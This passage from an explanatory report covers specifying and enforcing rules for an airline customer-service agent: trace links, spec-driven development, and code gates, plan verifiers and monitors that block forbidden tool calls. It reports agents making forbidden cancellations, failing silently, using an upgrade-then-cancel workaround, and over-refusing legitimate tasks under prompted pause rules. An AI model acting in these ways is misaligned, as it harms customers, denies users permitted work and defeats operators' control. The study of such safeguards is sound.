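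In one example, a property website has to "remove the record" when an owner deletes a property. Some translations erase the record, and others hide it but keep it for audits. The user reads both interpretations in ordinary language and picks one. This method uses the inconsistency of language models as a signal of ambiguity, much as Hall and Eiers did with their dialysis requirements. As with two formal languages, it misses an ambiguity if the model resolves it the same way every time.

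The solver then searches for situations in which two rules apply and require incompatible actions. One set of rules for an online shop requires it to fulfil any order that is in stock, but forbids it to fulfil one that the customer has cancelled and the shop has refunded. These rules clash if the customer resubmits the cancelled order. At the airline, this search would find the clash over bereaved customers, which a simple consistency check misses, and the tool could prompt the user to choose which rule takes precedence. It could also identify situations that no rule covers. The specification permits anything in those situations, so it is also incomplete in Lahiri's sense.

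For each finding, the user chooses between keeping the requirement and accepting a proposed change. The main burden on the user is the number of questions, and Kiro gives no figures for that number or for accuracy. It identifies unwritten knowledge as the weak point. For example, if nothing states that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it, the solver may report conflicts in situations that can't arise. A model proposes such background assumptions and the tool keeps the ones that recur, but these may still be false for a particular business.

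The tool also proposes requirements that nobody mentioned. In the property example, it added a rule against deleting a property with active leases. The rule is sensible, but the website's owner still has to decide whether to adopt it. Users can also let a second model answer the questions. This saves time, but the specification then records the model's guesses, and nobody has confirmed that they match the intent.

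None of these methods checks what the basic terms of a formula refer to. Any manager would accept a trace in which the assistant acknowledges a death before asking for booking details, but the trace does not show whether the program evaluating the conversation counts "Death noted" as an acknowledgement. To find out, the manager has to read actual conversations and compare them with the program's results.

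## Tracing requirements through prompts, code and tests

The airline now has interview notes, a hazard analysis, a system prompt, formulas, checking code and test conversations. Suppose the finance department extends free cancellation from 24 hours after booking to 48. Somebody then has to find everything that depends on the old figure, including a sentence in the prompt, the definition of "recent" in the formula and the tests whose right answers have changed. Trace links are records of these connections, and they have three uses:

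- Following the links forward from a requirement shows whether some part of the system answers it and some test checks it.
- Following them back from a prompt clause, a function or a test shows whether it has a reason to exist.
- After a change, they show what people have to recheck.

A trace link records only that somebody believes two items belong together. Tests and proofs are needed to check whether the code is correct. But *ReqToCode* (Schlathölter, 2026) cites Mäder and Egyed's finding that developers with access to maintained links did maintenance tasks faster and more correctly. It also cites a survey of 55 practitioners, 80% of whom named cost as the main barrier to using such links.

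### What certification rules and law require

Trace links are compulsory in some industries. Schlathölter names the standards for cars (ISO 26262), medical devices (IEC 62304) and aircraft (DO-178C), which all require developers to trace every requirement to its implementation and verification.

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way of showing that airborne software is fit to fly. It requires two-way links, which for the more critical software run from the aircraft system's requirements, through two levels of software requirements, to the source code. Other links connect the requirements to test cases, test procedures and results. The links between requirements and code let reviewers confirm that the code implements every requirement and contains no unrequested functions. Developers may add requirements that come from their own design decisions, but they must report these to the engineers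 who assess the aircraft's safety.

DO-178C also covers the tools that developers use. If a tool replaces or automates a step that the standard requires, and nobody checks its output, the team has to qualify the tool by writing down what it must do and producing evidence that it does so. The requirements are strictest when the tool's output becomes part of the flying software, because an error in the tool could then introduce an error into that software. They are less strict for a tool that can only fail to detect an error.

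A team can therefore let a language model write code without qualifying the model, provided that people review and test the code as they would any other. If the team relied on a model's unchecked output to show that every requirement had a link, it would need to qualify the model. That would be very hard, because the model accepts any text as input and its provider may replace it. If a model writes formal proofs, the team can qualify the proof checker instead of the model.

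The EU's AI Act requires records of another kind for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that filter job applications. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to cover the design, the tests and later changes. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs, and Article 19 normally requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months. The stated aim of logging is traceability, which here means being able to reconstruct what the system did. A log could show that the assistant cancelled a booking at 14:05 without showing which requirement permitted it. None of these articles requires a link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

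These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller firms. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that providers of high-risk systems must still keep a plan for monitoring them after sale.

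Handling flight bookings is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the airline would be keeping trace links for its own benefit.

### Why a prompt is a poor record

A trace link needs a definite item at each end, but prompts tend to mix what people want with how to build it. Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026), in *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, divide a prompt's content into three parts, which they call the Prompt Triangle: functionality and quality (what the system should do and how well), general solutions (choices of technology and architecture), and specific solutions (detailed implementation instructions). Their example is a request for a weather app that is fast and accessible (functionality and quality), uses the React library (a general solution), and shows humidity and wind (a specific solution).

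They applied this scheme to 359 opening prompts from ChatGPT conversations that developers shared in 2023. A language model sorted the prompts, and the researchers reviewed the results. Of the 290 prompts that concerned coding, 247 contained all three parts and only 2 stated a requirement alone. The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. A person who uses the weather app might well regard seeing the humidity as a requirement, although the scheme counts it as a specific solution.

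Those prompts were requests for software, but the airline's system prompt contains a similar mixture. The cancellation rule expresses what the airline wants. The instruction to check the rule before cancelling is there because the booking software does not check it. If the airline later adds the check to the software, somebody may want to shorten the prompt, but its text does not show which sentence was only a workaround.

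The reasons for a prompt's wording are also easy to lose. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, point out that intent stated only in a chat disappears when the session ends, so teammates cannot review it and later agents cannot read it. Even if a team keeps every version of a system prompt, the history may show that a sentence was added in March but not the complaint that led to it.

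There is little evidence on how prompts change over a project. *The Prompt Triangle* (Chakraborty and Steghöfer, 2026) registers a study of this, with an experiment on 30 developers and a target of at least 150 uploaded conversations. Chakraborty and Steghöfer expect developers to add more and more specific solutions as they work, and plan to submit the results in April 2027.

Better record-keeping would solve these problems, but it would not link a prompt clause to the part of the model that carries it out. An engineer could point to the line or two of ordinary code that implements the 24-hour limit. The assistant uses the same parameters to process every sentence of the prompt, and the airline cannot identify any part of the model that implements this one. The airline can therefore trace a clause only to tests and observed behaviour.

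This weakens two of the three uses. Reviewers can spot a function with no link to a requirement, but unwanted model behaviour is found only when a test or a customer triggers it. After changing a clause, developers can't rely on the links to tell which tests are safe to skip, because edits and model updates can also alter behaviour that the prompt never mentions. A developer can delete a clause and rerun the tests to see what it contributes, but the result may not hold for the next version of the model.

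### A trace table for the airline

Within these limits, the airline can still keep a useful record. Part of it might look like this, with invented results:

| Source | Prompt clause | Test | Result | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare conditions, kept by finance | Cancel only if the booking meets the cancellation rule. | 1,000 requests to cancel ineligible bookings | No wrongful cancellations | Model A, prompt 12 |
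| Hazard analysis: cancelling too early | Do not cancel a booking that the customer wants to replace until the new one has a confirmation number. | 200 requests to replace a booking | 3 early cancellations | Model A, prompt 12 |
| Interview with the head of customer service | If the customer mentions a death, acknowledge it before asking for booking details. | 100 conversations that mention a death | 97 judged to comply | Model A, prompt 11 |
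| Decision by finance: a delay alone gives no right to cancel | (none) | (none) | – | – |
| (none) | Do not offer a voucher unless the customer asks. | 50 complaints about delays | All comply | Model A, prompt 12 |

Finance's decision about delays has no clause in the prompt and no test, so nobody knows whether the assistant follows it. The voucher clause works perfectly, but nobody has recorded why it exists. It may be a leftover, or it may prevent a kind of fraud that only one former employee knew about. The test result for bereaved customers is out of date because it comes from an earlier prompt.

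When finance extends the limit to 48 hours, the first row shows which clause and test to revise. But the revision creates prompt 13, so every result in the table then comes from a prompt the airline no longer uses. If ordinary code computed eligibility, the row could also name the function, and engineers could inspect what else depends on it. The last column is useful only if the provider offers fixed versions of its model.

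### Recovering links that nobody recorded

Many projects have no such table, or have one that is long out of date. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that AI-written code typically lacks links to the requirements or prompts behind it. They tested whether GPT-5 could reconstruct links between requirements and code in three public Java projects on tourism, healthcare and drones. Each project has a reference list of true links, which make up 1% to 4.6% of all possible pairs of a requirement and a code file.

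Earlier tools first retrieve the files whose text most resembles the requirement, then query a model about each one separately. Files missed at retrieval never reach the model, so with 20 files retrieved for each requirement, average recall (the share of true links found) cannot exceed 59.5%. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave GPT-5 the requirement and the whole codebase. They used a cautious prompt and an inclusive one, which told the model to risk wrong links rather than miss true ones.

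They also tried two ways of having models check the links. In self-correction, one model generates a critique of the proposed links and another revises them. In debate, one model generates arguments for linking files to the requirement, another generates arguments against it, and a third decides. Precision is the share of proposed links that are true, so a person reviews an average of 1/precision links for each true one.

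| Method | Recall | Precision | Links reviewed per true link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve similar files first | 42.3% | 43.6% | 2.3 |
| Whole codebase, cautious prompt | 50.4% | 43.5% | 2.3 |
| Whole codebase, inclusive prompt | 80.9% | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Inclusive prompt with self-correction | 66.5% | 26.9% | 3.7 |
| Inclusive prompt with debate | 71.0% | 24.5% | 4.1 |

With the inclusive prompt, a reviewer would examine 4.2 links for each true one in the tourism project and 8.6 in the healthcare project. That is still far less work than examining every pair, since the model proposed only about 13% of the pairs on average. Banerjee and colleagues consider the extra reviewing worthwhile because people can reject a wrong link more easily than they can find a missing one.

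Adding a check to the inclusive prompt left fewer links to review but also discarded true ones. In the drone project, debate halved the number of links to review but lowered recall by 19 percentage points. Debate was better at finding new links when the model started cautiously, raising average recall from 50.4% to 60.2%.

For example, one requirement in the healthcare project calls for a screen that displays a laboratory procedure with the names of the patient and the technician. The procedure's record stores only their identification numbers, so the names come from other files, including one whose comments describe it as handling authentication. With the cautious prompt, a single model found one of the six relevant files, and debate found three. With the inclusive prompt, debate found a fourth but proposed sixteen files in all.

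The models relied heavily on names and comments, which can mislead. The tourism project's comments were imperfectly translated from Italian, and one of them reversed the meaning of the code it described. The reference lists are also questionable. In the drone project, a requirement that waypoints have a latitude, longitude and altitude is linked to 76 of the 184 files, many of which only handle coordinates indirectly, so some of the links the models missed may be ones that an engineer would not have recorded. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models would probably do better.

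Links between documents raise similar problems. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) asked models from 2024 whether particular design descriptions fulfilled requirements for a NASA instrument. Changing "fulfill" to "directly fulfill" raised GPT-4o mini's precision from 0.38 to 0.49 and left its recall at 0.56. But a small Llama model given a longer prompt with the same word rejected nearly every pair, and they suspect that "directly" was the cause. GPT-4o mini's best setting included two solved examples chosen to be unlike each other, and reached a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.40, so a reviewer would check 2.5 proposed links for each true one. Only about 18 of the dataset's 45 true links were in the final test, so a few links more or less would change these figures noticeably.

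Recovered links help in understanding an old system or estimating the effects of a change, but they are weak evidence that every requirement has been addressed. In the best case above, the model missed about a fifth of the true links. These are among the 87% of pairs it did not propose, so finding them would take most of the manual search that the model was supposed to replace.

### Building links in from the start

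The alternative is to record each link when someone writes the code, while the reason is still known. Many developers put a requirement's number in a comment, but they get no warning if they mistype the number or somebody deletes the requirement. Schlathölter proposes making the link part of the program. A tool reads the official list of requirements and generates a small piece of code for each one. Developers refer to that piece in the functions that implement the requirement and the tests that check it.

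When the organisation withdraws a requirement, the tool first marks the generated code as outdated, and developers see a warning wherever they have used that code. After a grace period, the tool deletes the code, and the program will not build until somebody has dealt with every remaining reference. The tool can also compare when a requirement last changed with the history of the code that refers to it. If finance changed the 24-hour limit and nobody edited the eligibility function, this comparison would reveal the mismatch.

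Schlathölter illustrates this design proposal with an example but does not measure how much work it saves or how many broken links it prevents. The design guarantees that a reference points to an existing requirement, but not that the code next to it meets that requirement. A developer or a coding agent could attach a valid reference to the wrong function, and the program would still build.

The airline could apply the same idea to its prompt by storing every clause in a file with an identifier, a source and a list of tests, and generating the system prompt from that file. An ordinary program could block the release of a new prompt if a clause had no source, a requirement had no test, or the latest results came from another version of the prompt or model. These checks would have caught the delay decision, the voucher clause and the outdated result in the trace table. The airline would then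 know what it had tested, although the model's behaviour would be no more predictable.

### Specifications written for coding agents

Many developers have started to keep written specifications again because AI agents can read them. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification, usually as a plain text file, and the agent then writes code from it. Agarwal and colleagues collected 470,795 such files from 73,030 public code repositories, nearly all of them dating from 2025 or later. They studied 266 active and popular repositories closely, analysed discussions on Reddit, and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development.

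The files preserve intent that would otherwise be lost when a chat ends, and some people discovered by writing a specification what they had not yet decided. Most practitioners also thought that agents worked more reliably with a specification, though they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that the approach used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove that it improved the code.

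Like prompts, the specifications mix requirements with solutions. Toolmakers mostly advise leaving out implementation detail, but an estimated 77.6% of the files in the studied repositories include it. Developers add it because agents lack information about a company's internal systems or conventions. Three-quarters of the files with this detail name particular functions, file paths, library versions or similar items, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same, so these specifications become outdated sooner. The reasons behind decisions are often missing because agents draft most of the archived records and describe only what changed.

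Agarwal and colleagues distinguish implementation drift, where the code departs from the specification, from spec decay, where the specification goes out of date. Suppose the specification sets a session to expire after 30 minutes. If the agent builds one that lasts 60, that is implementation drift. If the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code, that is spec decay. Comparing the specification with the code shows the same disagreement in both cases, and only a person can decide which is wrong.

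How often specifications decay is unknown. In the repositories examined by one study, 81.5% of the specification files have only one recorded change, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were neglected. Some tools write a new file for each piece of work instead of revising an old one, and the most common tool moves finished files to an archive, which hides their earlier history. Some practitioners also intend to keep one current specification, while others intend to add a new record for every change, and a few to discard the specification once the code exists.

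Participants mainly described checking code against specifications when a change was complete. Those who wanted to detect later mismatches had to build their own checks, and one toolmaker's automatic check worked only about half the time. The risk is greatest when a change affects behaviour that other specifications describe, because somebody has to know that those specifications exist. Small fixes are a particular weakness because most developers use specifications for large new features but not for bugs. For example, an urgent fix to the airline's booking code could change the cancellation rule without anyone updating a document.

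People may not read the documents closely either. Most of the tool users interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them, and nearly all participants relied mainly on tests that agents had written. In the public repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines of specifications, although people may have discussed the files elsewhere.

If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and the trace table would still show complete links and passing tests. Some participants therefore insisted that an agent must not review its own work. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet, even when agents produce everything else.

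## Enforcing rules outside the prompt

Good trace records show the airline which prompt clauses it has tested, but the model can still break any of them. For some rules, the airline can stop relying on the model by using a gate, which is ordinary code that checks each action before it takes effect.

In the benchmark that supplies the airline policy, only the policy itself guards against a forbidden cancellation, because the cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) closes this gap by changing one function that every tool call already passed through.

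### How a rule becomes a gate

The model never touches the booking system directly. It writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool. A gate works between these two steps:

1. The model proposes a call, such as cancelling a particular booking because of illness.
2. The gate reads the arguments and looks up the current booking record.
3. The gate applies the rule.
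4. If the rule permits the action, the tool runs. If not, the tool does not run, and the model receives the reason in place of a result, so that it can try something else.

The airline's cancellation rule, which an earlier section wrote as a formula, looks like this as a check:

```
before cancel(booking, reason):
    if the record is missing or incomplete  -> reject: "cannot confirm eligibility"
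    if any segment has flown                -> reject: "trip begun, transfer to a human"
    if booked within the last 24 hours      -> allow
    if the airline cancelled the flight     -> allow
    if the cabin is business                -> allow
    if insured and the policy covers reason -> allow
    otherwise                               -> reject: "no ground for cancelling"
```

Most of these facts come from the airline's own records, so a customer who gives the wrong booking date cannot change the outcome. The benchmark includes a customer who does this to get a forbidden cancellation. Reddy and colleagues found that agents with a gate handled this customer correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without one in at most 1 of 16.

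The reason for cancelling is different because it exists only in the conversation, so the gate relies on what the model enters. If the model enters "illness" for a customer who has changed plans, the gate allows the cancellation. The airline could take the model out of this step by having customers pick a reason from a menu, though they could still pick a false one.

### The airline experiment

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues measured how much such gates help. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, attempted each of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks five times and succeeded in 74 of the 250 runs. Of the failures they observed, 78% were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. To someone reading the transcript, the task would seem to have gone well.

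They then added four gates. The table shows what each one blocks and how often its rejections were correct, judged against the benchmark's own solutions and pooled over several runs.

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read first | Changing a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Wrong bag charges, or removing bags | 42 | 2 (5%) |
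| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

With the gates, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the original gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

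The agent also became more consistent, as measured by pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| With four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

Without gates, 4 of the 50 tasks succeeded in all five runs. With gates, 13 did.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected at least one call in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 runs, so it probably still attempted forbidden changes, although some rejections may have been mistaken.

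Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the cheap model's 12-point improvement. In tests that removed single gates from a larger set of five, removing the cancellation gate lowered success by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. A 2-point drop is small for a gate credited with most of the gain, so the evidence that the gates help as a set is stronger than the evidence about each gate's share. The baggage gate clearly needed rewriting, since 40 of its 42 rejections blocked changes that the correct solution required.

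Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have helped as much as the gates. Part of the gain may come from the rejection messages, which describe the model's errors. They wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so the repeat shows that the result is stable across runs but doesn't show whether it extends to new tasks.

Gates were also tested on eight retail tasks where the tools already refuse forbidden actions. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, but the difference could be due to chance, and much of it came from a coding error that made one gate block valid second attempts. If the airline controls its booking software, the simplest solution is to put the cancellation rule in the cancellation tool.

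### Which rules fit in a gate

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through the policies of three agent benchmarks sentence by sentence. They judged that code could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements, including 42 of the 51 in the airline policy. Nearly all of these needed only simple mechanisms, mostly checks on a tool's arguments.

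When the enforceable rules were only in the prompt, GPT-4o broke them in 52% of the airline tasks and GPT-5 in 20%, with another 10% of GPT-5's runs unclear. Gates reduced this to zero because they reject every call that breaks an encoded rule. With gates, task success went from 36% to 48% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 70% for GPT-5, but neither change was statistically significant. For an in-car assistant, task success rose from 59% to 72%, which was statistically significant.

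Hong and colleagues could not put four kinds of requirement into code:

- rules about tone and manner;
- rules against making up information;
- rules about the order in which to conduct a conversation;
- rules that depend on common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks.

Whether code can enforce a rule depends partly on how the airline designs the assistant. *PROBE* (2026), a test environment for flight booking, has 20 policies, and code can check 16 of them. One of the four that need judgement is getting explicit confirmation before a change, because customers can agree in countless ways. Hong and colleagues, however, list confirmation as a rule that code can enforce if the software shows its own confirmation request.

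The same approach would help prevent the assistant from cancelling a booking before the replacement is secure. The record doesn't show whether a customer wants to replace a booking, so a gate cannot check for that. But the airline could give the assistant a single "replace" tool that always secures the new seat before it cancels the old booking. The model might still call "cancel" instead, so the software could also ask the customer to confirm that they want to cancel without a replacement.

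A gate also cannot make anything happen. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that a gate which decides before each irreversible action can fully enforce only rules of the form "this must never happen". His counterexample is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate cannot determine at the time of payment whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to comply. For the airline, a gate can therefore stop wrongful cancellations but cannot ensure that an eligible customer who asks for a cancellation gets one.

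### Prompted and enforced rules in other tasks

For some tasks, software can construct the whole answer instead of checking what the model proposes. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRun*, did this for training plans for runners. Every plan had to satisfy five safety rules:

- at most two intense sessions a week;
- no intense sessions on consecutive days;
- a cap on the weekly distance;
- no single day with more than half of the week's distance;
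- no more than a tenth of the week's distance at high intensity.

The model translates the runner's request into settings, such as a rest day on Friday. A solver searches for a plan that satisfies the rules and those settings. If the solver finds none, the model gets feedback and tries again. Chen and colleagues used five models and 400 requests to compare this method with putting the rules in the prompt and with letting the model write its own planning code.

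| Method | Plans that satisfy all five rules | Range across models | Score for following the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 79.1% | 62.0–99.8% | 69.2 |
| Model writes its own code | 97.6% | 96.0–100% | 80.3 |
| Solver | 100% | 100% | 81.5 |

With the rules in the prompt, GPT-5 produced safe plans 99.8% of the time, or about one unsafe plan in 400. For a model this strong, the solver hardly changes the measured rate, but it guarantees that plans follow the rules, which a high rate in tests does not. "Safe" here means only that a plan satisfies the five rules, which come from a running coach's guidelines and may not suit every runner. Chen and colleagues also left out requests that no safe plan could satisfy, where a runner's wishes conflict with the rules.

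Prompted rules can also make a model too cautious. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, June 2026) tested agents that managed staff records and computer systems. In 120 scenarios the agent was supposed to stop because it lacked information, could not confirm the state of the system or had no authorisation. In another 24, the user had supplied everything needed, including approval. The study compared agents with no special rule, agents whose prompt told them when to pause, and agents with a checkpoint in front of their tools.

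| Model | Legitimate tasks completed: no rule | Prompt | Checkpoint | Hazardous cases stopped: prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 75.8% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% | 75.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
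| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 90.8% |

With the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o and the two Claude models refused nearly every legitimate task. They kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same text made GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models safer and more useful. A developer who tested the prompt on one model could therefore get a very different result after switching to another.

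The checkpoint gave more even results, but only part of it is code, which checks whether required fields are present and whether the system's state is confirmed. A separate GPT-4o model judges whether the user has authorised the action. The checkpoint's advantage in completed tasks is also hard to interpret. Stopping actions cannot alone explain why Claude Sonnet completed 75% of legitimate tasks with the checkpoint and 25% with no rule. The agents' instructions or the checkpoint's feedback probably made some of the difference. There were only 24 legitimate scenarios, so each one changes the completion rate by about 4 percentage points.

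### Checking the plan before the first action

A gate checks one action at a time, so it may reject a step after earlier steps have already left the customer in a bad position. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that also checks the agent's plan before the agent acts. The model writes the plan in a small programming language, setting out each tool call and the condition for moving on to the next. A verifier then examines every path through the plan to check that each call has valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck and that no path breaks a policy rule.

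Suppose the first plan looks up a booking, calculates its age and cancels if the booking is less than 24 hours old. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks whether the customer has flown a segment. The model receives the error and revises the plan, with up to eight retries. If some rules remain unverified, the agent proceeds with the best plan it has. In either case, a monitor checks every action during the run and can reject it. After a rejection, the plan helps the agent find an alternative.

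He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. It broke none of the encoded rules. On average, it completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. The airline results were:

| Model | Best alternative: success without a violation | Soteria | Cost per task without safeguards | Cost with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% | 60% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
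| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 62% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 70% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |

The monitor prevents violations. When He and colleagues used verified plans without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations in the 50 airline tasks and Gemini committed 22, because agents do not always follow their plans. The plans mainly help agents finish their tasks. They can also include steps that must eventually happen, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a gate alone cannot cause.

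The improvement in success is less certain than the absence of violations. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a system that checks actions against rules as they occur, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The results also depend on how a violation is defined. An agent that cancels a booking without first calling the tool that checks for flown segments commits a violation even if the customer has not flown. On a benchmark of long office and computing tasks, the two Claude models completed more tasks without a violation when they used Soteria, but fewer tasks overall. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% of all tasks without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation.

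### What a gate guarantees

The cancellation gate guarantees that each cancellation passing through it satisfies the encoded rule, according to the data available at the time. This holds for every conversation, including untested ones, regardless of the prompt or model the airline uses. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the gate guarantees part of the specification in every run. The guarantee still depends on four conditions.

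The code has to express the right rule. One published formula for airline cancellations accepts any insured booking, whereas the airline's policy also requires the insurance to cover the customer's reason. Of the 64 combinations of the six yes-or-no facts involved, the formula and the policy disagree on only one, in which an insured passenger outside business class has a reason that isn't covered and no other ground for cancelling. But that includes every such passenger who simply changes their mind, and an agent could cancel their booking and still count as fully compliant under the formula.

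A rule that is correct for single actions may also miss a problem in a sequence of actions. In one run without safeguards, an agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the run received full credit on the benchmark. The cancellation gate would allow it too, because the booking is already in business class when the gate checks the record. The airline has to decide whether it objects to this. If it does, the gate also needs to check the booking's history.

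The check has to cover every way the system can take the action. If a second tool for editing bookings can remove all of a customer's flights, the airline needs to enforce the rule in that tool too.

The data must be true and current, because a gate that reads the wrong cabin class will apply the rule to the wrong facts. The gate in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, because the model's statements may be wrong.

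Finally, the gate has to fail closed, rejecting the action when it cannot complete the check. The gates in the July experiment fail open: if one crashes, the software lets the original call through. This avoids wrongful rejections but gives up the guarantee in those cases. The wording of a rule can also make a gate fail open. "Block unless the booking is eligible" and "block if the booking is ineligible" give the same result when every fact is known. If the record is missing, the first blocks the cancellation and the second allows it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the first form in their system for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

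### Wrong rejections and stranded tasks

A gate applies a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one. Yu and colleagues found several mistaken rules when they had a language model turn written policies into gates. A retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. Simple automatic checks, without further use of a model, repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of the 53 retail rules.

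Those checks do not show whether a working rule is sensible. For a telephone company, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. The airline could test its gates on past conversations in the same way before using them. But, as Ray also points out, recordings made without a gate do not show what the agent would do after a rejection.

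With the corrected rules in place, the share of an airline agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, judged against a separate set of reference rules. In retail it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline's starting figure is 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the confirmation rule. The gate appears to have blocked little legitimate work for the airline, since the agent made 119 permitted changes without it and 113 with it. Forbidden changes fell from 234 to 3.

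Even a correct rejection can leave a task unfinished. In one of the July tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o mini, which found no permitted alternative and failed all five runs. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with two small open models in *The Verifier Tax*. Their checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. Checking also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models processed.

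This is weak evidence that enforcement destroys usefulness. The same agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks without a violation when they had no checker, so the checker did not cause the low figure. The checker was also a language model rather than a deterministic gate, and the system let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study. In later results from Hong, Reddy and He and their respective colleagues, task success mostly held steady or rose, probably because stronger models make better use of a rejection message.

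The airline has to decide what happens to customers after a rejection. If the booking database goes down, a gate that fails closed refuses every cancellation, even for customers whose 24 hours are about to run out. Letting rejected customers reach human staff would limit the harm. Staff also need a way to report wrong rejections, since the affected customers may just give up.

### Rules that need judgement

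A gate cannot enforce considerate treatment or the voucher clause, which forbids offering a voucher unless the customer asks. Hong and colleagues suggest turning a rule like the voucher clause into code by blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The airline could enforce this, but a customer who wrote "what will you do to make up for this?" would get nothing. A weaker rule like this makes sense when a mistaken payment is worse than a disappointed customer.

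The airline can also have a second model judge each reply before the customer sees it. Ray shows that when a rule rests on such a fallible judgement, the airline can reduce missed violations only so far without blocking more acceptable replies. Only better information can change that limit. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies are inconsiderate, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would stop 18 inconsiderate replies, miss 2 and stop 49 acceptable ones. That may be acceptable if the assistant only has to reword each flagged reply, but not if each flag ends the conversation.

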